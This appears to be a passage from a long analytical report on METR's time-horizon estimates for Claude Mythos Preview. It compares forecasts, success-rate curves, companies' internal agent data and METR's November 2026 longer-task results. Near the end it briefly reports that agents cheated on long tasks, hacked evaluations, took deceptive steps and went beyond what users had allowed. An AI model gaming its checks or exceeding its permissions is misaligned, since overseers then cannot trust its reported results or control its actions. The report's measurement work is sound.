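Mythos Preview's estimated lead over Opus 4.6 is larger at 80% success than at 50%. Its 80% time horizon is about 3.1 hours, 2.7 times Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, while its 50% time horizon is only 1.45 times Opus 4.6's. The previous leader at 80% was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a time horizon of 90 minutes.

The two gaps differ because Opus 4.6 has a shallower curve. According to the fitted curves, Opus 4.6 passes about 81% of one-hour tasks and Mythos Preview about 91%, so Mythos Preview fails about half as often. On four-hour tasks, the success rates are 66% and 76%. On 16-hour tasks, they are 46% and 52%, a difference too small to detect with five tasks.

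The gain at 80% is the better supported of the two, because the suite has many more tasks around three hours than around 16. This large gain also follows a slow period, when the record at 80% rose only from 30 minutes with o3 in April 2025 to 90 minutes with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. A line through the record-setters since 2024 predicts about 2.4 hours for April 2026, so Mythos Preview is somewhat above the trend at 80% too.

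### What forecasters expected

In the month between Mythos Preview's announcement and METR's result, several people predicted the model's time horizon. Their forecasts ranged from 16 to 87 hours, though all relied on test scores that Anthropic had published.

Donahue's prediction was the most accurate. He combined companies' reported benchmark scores into one capability score per model and compared these scores with METR's time horizons. A straight line on a logarithmic scale closely fitted the data for 14 models from o1 onwards, and the line predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its time horizon from the others, the typical error was 9%.

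The close match is partly luck. With older models included, the prediction ranged from 8 to 27 hours, depending on the type of curve. The main method also underestimated Opus 4.6, giving it about nine hours instead of 12. Donahue was predicting the April version's time horizon from its published scores, while METR tested the early version, which Barry considers notably less capable.

Another forecaster worked from scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from public code projects. Opus 4.6 had solved 80.8% of them, and Mythos Preview solved 93.9%. The forecaster used the timestamps on people's code changes to estimate how long each problem had taken them, then calculated what time horizon would produce each score. This gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of about 34 hours.

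This method is unreliable near the top of the scale, because some of the benchmark's problems may be impossible to solve as written and nobody knows exactly how many. The same calculation gave Opus 4.6 six hours, half of METR's figure. Donahue also made a prediction from the SWE-bench Verified score alone, by comparing earlier models' scores with their METR results, and got 11 hours. Two reasonable ways of converting the same 93.9% score therefore give results that differ by a factor of three.

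The highest forecasts came from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so the scores are comparable even between models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, mostly from internal benchmarks.

In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, read the scores off Anthropic's graph and compared them with METR's results for earlier models. The fit was very close, and it predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Another forecaster assumed that Mythos Preview was 8.6 months of ordinary progress ahead of Opus 4.6, with time horizons doubling every three months. That gives 2.86 doublings, which would raise a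 12-hour horizon to 87 hours.

| Forecast for Mythos Preview | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue's capability scores | 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 34 hours | 11 hours |
| abstatisticalconsulting's ECI comparison | 40 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Months of progress inferred from the ECI | 87 hours | – |
| METR's estimate for the early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

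METR's 50% interval includes every forecast except 87 hours. The consultant had warned that METR's suite was unlikely to produce a time horizon as high as 40 hours, since its longest task takes 30 hours. He or she suggested the 80% time horizon as a fairer test. On that measure, Donahue was again closest, and the consultant's forecast was nearly 80% too high. Part of the gap may be because METR tested the weaker version.

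On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 held the record, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised the figure in case the faster recent pace continued.

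After METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecast looked much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. By early April, Mythos Preview's point estimate was within the range originally forecast for December, which supports the revision but is far from proving the new figure right.

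Cotra also reported that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. This helps explain why the next model was hard to measure with METR's suite. A stronger model could still solve these tasks more consistently, but Opus 4.6 had left only five unsolved.

### The jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index

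Anthropic's own scores give the strongest reason to think Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than METR's chart suggests. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the ECI scores of its leading models, one before a chosen break point and one after. The second line was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as the first.

The range is wide because the result depends on where the break is. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. One unusually strong model can produce that increase without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

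In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its previous models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the lead equals about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the normal margin of error.

By the consultant's conversion, a lead of 5.8 points corresponds to about 1.4 doublings of the time horizon. If Mythos Preview had been that far above METR's post-2024 trend, its time horizon would have been between 35 and 40 hours. That range is well within METR's interval, so the suite could have missed a jump of this size.

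Anthropic says that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ECI score precisely and that the error bars are large. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't check whether they favour the abilities that Anthropic trained for.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus disputes that there was much of a jump. He cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview is not far off the ECI trend. Naam reportedly used an AI model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, and at least one converted score doesn't match the public figure. The graph is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's result, but it still shows how much the size of the jump depends on which models Mythos Preview is compared with.

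The public index also suggests that Opus 4.6 is a misleading baseline for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists scores of 156 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 and 157 for GPT-5.2, but METR's suite gives Opus 4.6 about twice the time horizon of the other two. Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a few long machine learning tasks, so its 12-hour time horizon probably overstated its general ability. That would partly explain why the step up to Mythos Preview looks small.

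Results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, also suggest a large step. Donahue lists scores of 53.4% for Opus 4.6, 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. The companies reported these scores themselves, and Mythos Preview's is for the April version, but a lead of at least 20 points over three closely matched models is hard to attribute to noise.

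Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that the jump was part of a longer acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The scores began rising faster around October 2025, several months before Mythos Preview.

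Before that investigation, one could argue from the public models' scores alone for a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. thezvi accepts this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but says that the unreleased models make the argument untenable. The comparison uses capability scores, not time horizons. METR's longer tasks, on which Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, provide a separate test of the trend.

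## What does a 16-hour time horizon say about the work the model can do?

Mythos Preview's time horizon is 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at an 80% success rate. Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggests that AI agents are much less reliable on everyday research work than on METR's tasks, but the companies measure success and task length differently.

### The 80% time horizon

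Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon is about 3.1 hours in METR's data, roughly twice that of the next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives Mythos Preview's as four hours, which doesn't match the data file behind METR's chart.

The 50% time horizon is 5.6 times as long as the 80% one because the model's success rate changes slowly with task length. Going from 50% to 80% success means dividing the odds of failure by four, from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 4. With Mythos Preview's slope of about 0.80, halving a task's length divides those odds by only 1.74. Dividing them by four takes two and a half halvings, which shortens the task from 17.4 hours to about three. Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.60 and needs 3.3 halvings, so its 80% time horizon is a tenth of its 50% one.

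Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that with a slope of 1 or less, the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% one. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% ones. Mythos Preview's ratio is therefore ordinary, and Opus 4.6's is unusual.

### Ord's half-life model

A simple theory, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), predicts a smaller gap. Many tasks consist of a series of steps, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. Longer tasks have more steps, so Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute of work a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would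 pass half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks.

If *t* is the task length and *h* is the half-life, the chance of success is:

**p = 2^(−t/h)**

Setting *p* to 0.8 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives t/h = log₂(1.25), or about 0.32. The predicted 80% time horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% one. That would be 5.6 hours instead of 3.1 for Mythos Preview, and 3.9 hours instead of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

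The table compares Ord's model with METR's fitted curve for Mythos Preview, using the same 50% time horizon of 17.4 hours for both.

| Task length | Constant risk of failure | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 85% | 76% |
| 8 hours | 73% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 53% | 52% |
| 32 hours | 28% | 38% |

METR's curve is flatter than a constant risk would imply. It predicts more failures on the short tasks and more successes on the very long ones, although no task in the suite is long enough to check the last row.

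### What a flatter curve can show

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant during a task and below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human experts. A Weibull curve through Mythos Preview's two published time horizons has a shape parameter of about 0.66, close to the earlier models' values.

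On this reading, an agent that has gotten through the first few hours of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the earlier ones. The risk of failure falls even more for people, so a person with the same 50% time horizon as an AI agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Ord mentioned another possible explanation for the same curve in a footnote to the original proposal: some tasks may be riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the rest, with a constant risk of failure within each task. Its overall success rate falls by a fifth between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, from 73% to 58%. It falls by about a fifth again between 16-hour and 32-hour tasks, but over 16 additional hours instead of four. By then the agent is failing nearly all the risky tasks, so almost all its successes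 come from the safer ones.

Zhao proves that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the risk rises. One of the paper's illustrations happens to use a slope of 0.8, the same as Mythos Preview's, and shows that falling, constant and rising risks can all produce the same curve.

Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. If the risk is constant within each task, a model is as likely to pass a task in both of two runs as it is to pass a task twice as long in one run. If the risk falls as the task goes on, passing both runs is less likely than passing the longer task, and if the risk rises, it is more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in METR's first dataset, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In TH1.1,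 the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

The test relies on assumptions that METR's data can't check, most importantly that a short task is like the first part of a long one. Zhao also notes that the apparent rise might only mean that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Mythos Preview's flatter curve is therefore good evidence that the model fails some fairly short tasks, but it doesn't show that the model becomes steadier as it works.

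### How far "half the time" depends on the task

In METR's results, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third, which shows that much of an agent's unreliability comes from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of the same runs by Merlet Echavarría, who counted a task as passed only if the model passed it in four runs out of four. On TH1.1, this stricter requirement made the 50% time horizon 2.39 times shorter on average.

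If Mythos Preview followed that average, it would have a 50% chance of passing a task of about 7.3 hours four times in a row. The figure would be about 2.2 hours if all tasks of a given length were equally hard for the model and each run were independent. The difference comes from tasks that the model passes nearly every time.

A user who repeatedly gives a model the same kind of work can learn which jobs it handles and rely on it for those. The user can't know in advance whether the model will handle an unfamiliar job, and if it fails, trying again will often fail too.

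### Is 50% too low a bar?

Ord thinks much useful work requires a 99% success rate. METR lacks the tasks to measure a time horizon at that level. It notes that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and it expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

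That reply concerns the rate of improvement, not how long a task Mythos Preview could complete almost every time. That length depends heavily on the assumed curve. The model's 99% time horizon would be about 15 minutes with a constant risk of failure, about three minutes with METR's curve, and less than two minutes with the Weibull curve. Ord reports a much larger disagreement for earlier models, whose 99% time horizons were 20 times shorter with Hamilton's Weibull curves than with METR's formula. He concludes that nobody knows which is right.

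Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends partly on how quickly someone can check the result. Suppose a person gives Mythos Preview a 16-hour task, spends two hours checking the answer, and does the whole task themselves if the answer is wrong. With a 52% chance of success, this takes an average of 9.7 hours, a saving of almost 40%. If checking takes eight hours, the average rises to 15.7 hours and the saving nearly disappears. Both averages assume that the person spots every failure. Checking usually takes no human time in METR's suite, because a program does it.

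### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

METR's tasks can be done alone with little background, whereas ordinary work usually draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and often has goals that a program can't score. METR calls its tasks "much cleaner" than real economically valuable work and says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon in software could have a time horizon of minutes in another kind of work.

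Even within software, agents do worse on what METR calls messier tasks. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs for their March 2025 paper, they found that newer models used tools better and recovered from mistakes more often than an early version of GPT-4. The agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback on their progress or had to look for information they hadn't been told they would need.

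Automatic tests also miss some flaws in agents' work. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or fit badly with the rest of a project, and the project's maintainers may then reject it.

Open-ended research is even less like METR's tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested AI agents on the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave them thousands of dollars of credits to spend on running AI models. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers supplied the questions, and they rejected both of the papers that the agents wrote. Two papers are a very small sample, but few other tests require the agent to decide for itself which ideas are worth pursuing.

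### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

Naam argues from data inside AI companies that METR's chart is a misleading guide to real work. According to Naam, agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

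The second report, also called *Research acceleration*, came out in November and gives success rates for agents working on their own. The right-hand column below shows what METR's fitted curve predicts for Mythos Preview at the middle of each range.

| Task length | OpenAI's agents, March | OpenAI's agents, October | METR's curve for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 81% |
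| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 71% |

Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

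Google's evidence supports the same conclusion but is less informative about task length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. According to figures from the report cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to edit the other 88% or so. The delegation figures measure how much work people hand over completely, which isn't the same as a success rate.

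### Do the companies measure the same thing as METR?

Naam calculates that the benchmark figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But the benchmark figures are projections from capability scores, equivalent to 80% time horizons of roughly nine and six hours. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours is 12 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 21 times as long as Google's. This comparison is still uneven, because OpenAI's researchers were by then using newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

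Familiarity with the work may explain part of the gap. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, and in its small experiment with real software issues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, METR might list a 16-minute OpenAI task at 1.3 to 4.8 hours, a range that includes Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. But the experiment covered only five issues, so it can't show that familiarity explains the whole difference.

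The two measurements also differ in how they handle bad tasks and human help. METR repairs or removes tasks with confusing instructions, whereas a researcher's request may be vague or impossible, in which case the agent's failure is weak evidence about its ability. A researcher can also step in when an agent seems to be going wrong, and the agent then hasn't finished the task on its own, even if it would have recovered. In METR's tests, an agent can continue until it reaches its limit.

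Nobody chose OpenAI's tasks to be representative, either. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they may give agents harder work as the agents improve, or learn not to give them work they do badly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that such changes could explain part of the improvement since March.

Naam also says that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. But the growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. A curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to the two March figures in the table, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and one fitted to the October figures gives about 2.2 hours. That is one doubling every five months, only somewhat slower than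 the trend on METR's chart. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These are rough calculations, especially at 80%, because the shortest tasks in the data take two hours and the curves have to be extended far below that.

The agents are still useful to the people who work with them, despite their low success rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. Researchers can check an agent's work, correct it partway and keep the useful parts of a failed attempt. METR's time horizon doesn't measure any of that, so the internal data casts more doubt on Mythos Preview's ability to do two days of real work alone than on its value to someone who supervises it.

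## What did METR find when it measured with longer tasks in November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated time horizon chart that adds longer and more open-ended tasks, known as Time Horizon 2 (TH2). According to press reports, the best recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task length leading models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is close to that trend. Models still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgment.

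*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives no new estimate for Mythos Preview, so any comparison with the later results has to start from the May figure of at least 16 hours (point estimate 17.4 hours, interval 8.5 to 55 hours).

### Why METR needed longer tasks, and why they are hard to make

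The longest task in TH1.1 takes a person 30 hours, and METR's fitted curves become implausible soon after that. They give Mythos Preview a 34% chance of passing a 40-hour task and Claude Opus 4.6 a 33% chance. The curves cross at about 50 hours, so they predict that Opus 4.6, the older model, would do better on longer tasks, only because its curve is shallower. METR would need results on tasks of that length to correct this prediction.

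Human timings are the most obvious obstacle. METR spent several researcher-years collecting them for HCAST and RE-Bench, but still had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. To get three successful timings for each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, METR would need 300 attempts if half of them failed, as in the first suite. Those attempts would take up to 12,000 hours of expert time, nearly five times the total for the first suite. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners, this would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million before bonuses.

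The other problem, which money wouldn't solve, is that few long tasks are self-contained. Most work that takes a person 16 hours or more depends on outside factors, such as colleagues or earlier decisions. METR can remove those to make a fair test, but the test then resembles the real job less. One METR researcher expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length while the results became less informative, until the time horizon in its original form was no longer worth maintaining.

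In the spring, METR researchers were already working on substitutes. One was to have AI models estimate how long a task would take a person, after checking their estimates against tasks with known times. The researchers were also working on cheaper ways to collect human data and on using records of real work. Many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours, so METR might be able to tell whether AI makes research ten times faster without knowing whether a model's time horizon is above 200 hours.

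### MirrorCode

METR and Epoch AI tried to get around these obstacles with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Such tasks can be very long and still have a clear test of success, because the copy should do whatever the original does.

Models caught up with the MirrorCode benchmark almost at once. In April, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had recreated a 16,000-line toolkit for analysing biological data, a job that Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. A METR researcher said that models seemed to have partly solved MirrorCode while it was still in development, and that its tasks were less representative than those already in METR's suite.

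Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours doesn't rule out success on a task of several weeks, since on METR's curve the model has about a 24% chance of passing even an 80-hour task. More importantly, recreating a program suits AI agents particularly well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, groups it with finding security holes and making programs run faster. In all three, an agent can easily check whether it is making progress, and METR found that agents could complete such projects even when they would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting stealthily and predicting what an opponent would do.

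The mix of long tasks therefore has a large effect on the time horizon. If a third of a suite's 40-hour tasks resembled MirrorCode, and a model passed 90% of those but only 30% of the others, it would pass 50% overall. Its time horizon would be about 40 hours, even though it failed most of the tasks that don't come with an easy check. Without the MirrorCode-like tasks, the same model would have a much shorter time horizon.

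### The updated chart

The new tasks address both limits of the old suite. Some would take a person far longer than any task in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, including several METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the longer tasks as estimates. An appendix to the post by Kinniment and colleagues covers difficulty estimation and human baselines.

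The most specific results come from the technology news site The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). METR's headline figures are 50% time horizons, so "can complete" presumably means a 50% chance of success.

A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth in a year. Faisal gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, or eightfold growth in a year. The difference is too small to show that progress has sped up. The new doubling time is within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023, and slightly longer than the 105 days calculated from the record-setting models since 2024.

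The steady trend is useful evidence because much of the other recent evidence on the pace of AI research is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks earlier, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

A separate projection gives a similar figure for current models. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because converting capability scores into hours relies on METR's earlier time horizons. But it does suggest that the longer tasks produced roughly the result that extrapolating from the old chart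 would have predicted.

### Does the May estimate fit the new trend?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the record was 40 hours in mid-September and had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 14 hours on 7 April. Using the start of September instead gives 16 hours, and using the end gives 13. METR's point estimate of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview is about a month ahead of this trend, and "at least 16 hours" is almost on it.

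This is weak confirmation by itself, because the May interval is wide enough to fit almost any plausible trend.

The later result is more useful for narrowing the interval. The table shows how quickly time horizons must have grown between April and mid-September to reach 40 hours from different starting points.

| Mythos Preview's time horizon in April | Growth needed to reach 40 hours | Implied doubling time |
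|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.7 times | 2.4 months |
| 16 hours | 2.5 times | 4.0 months |
| 17.4 hours | 2.3 times | 4.4 months |
| 40 hours | None | No growth |
| 55 hours | 27% shorter | No growth |

A time horizon of 40 hours or more in April would mean that the leading models made no progress on this measure in five months. That is hard to believe, especially since OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on the longer research tasks between March and October. The low end of the interval would require unusually fast growth, which is less implausible. The November result therefore makes the upper half of METR's interval less likely, and values between about 10 and 25 hours fit best.

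This argument assumes that an hour on the new tasks means the same as an hour on the old ones. If METR's estimates for the new tasks are twice the true lengths, a model listed at 40 hours has a true time horizon of 20 hours, only 15% longer than Mythos Preview's 17.4. If the estimates are half the true lengths, the model's time horizon is 80 hours, and the doubling time since April is 2.4 months. The longest tasks in TH1.1 also have estimated lengths, so errors in the same direction in both sets would partly cancel out, but errors that affect only the new tasks would not.

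The doubling time over several years is less sensitive to corrections to human times. None of the corrections ErnestScribbler tested changed it by as much as 10%, and a 10% change would put the new figure between 3.2 and 4.0 months.

Results for models between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra do little to test the same trend line. It gives about 24 hours for late June, when METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's figures for that model vary too much depending on how cheating is treated.

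If the trend continues to the end of December, the record will be about 80 hours, far above Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours but below the revised guess of more than 100.

### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check the results of most tasks on METR's original chart. AI companies can use the same kind of check to train models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behaviour more likely. This has produced much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It works less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. A time horizon measured on checkable tasks might therefore grow quickly without the rest of a researcher's work improving similarly.

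METR tested this directly with tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, though press accounts differ on how much. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The accounts may be describing different standards, since a design could meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would want to run.

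These ratings are hard to convert into a time horizon. METR's curve requires a pass or a failure on each task, but two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is good. Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty here, because someone might think of an excellent evaluation in an afternoon while another person works for a month on a bad one. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't show how fast models are improving either, because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

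METR had seen the weakness in judgment before November. For its May risk report, it gave eight open-ended challenges to agents running on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The challenges ranged from breaking into METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. They contributed to METR's finding that agents were much weaker at strategic judgment than at projects whose results are easy to check.

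Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Kapoor also thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Two kinds of judgment task are a small sample, and skill at rating philosophical arguments may not predict skill at choosing experiments.

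OpenAI's internal results, published the same week, suggest a wide gap between checkable tasks and real work, even for the newest models. A curve with a 40-hour time horizon and Mythos Preview's slope predicts success on 89% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 83% of those that take four to eight. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% and 35% of tasks of those lengths. Differences in how METR and OpenAI choose tasks and estimate their length explain some of the shortfall, though people disagree about how much. The comparison is still a reason not to read "a working week" as a week of a researcher's job.

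### Why models are getting harder to measure

The title of the November post ends with the words "are getting harder to measure", although METR had just added longer tasks. One reason is how fast time horizons are growing. If they keep growing tenfold a year, a suite that can measure a 40-hour time horizon in autumn 2026 would need tasks of about 400 hours by autumn 2027. A person working full time would need ten weeks to complete one, and the record would grow by more than half in that time. METR could not time enough people on tasks that long to keep up, so it would have to rely even more on estimates.

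In its Progress Report, METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, including by hacking the evaluation. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive steps or went beyond what the user had allowed, either to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. Reviewers therefore have to examine successes as well as failures, and they have far more work to inspect when a task takes a person weeks.

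METR has begun to measure the effect of AI on research in other ways. Between March and June, it published a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how far AI automates AI research or software engineering. It also simulated working with models that can do 200-hour tasks. Such studies can address how much faster people work with AI, but they can't provide a more exact time horizon for Mythos Preview. For that, METR would have to run the model on tasks well above 16 hours with reliable human times.
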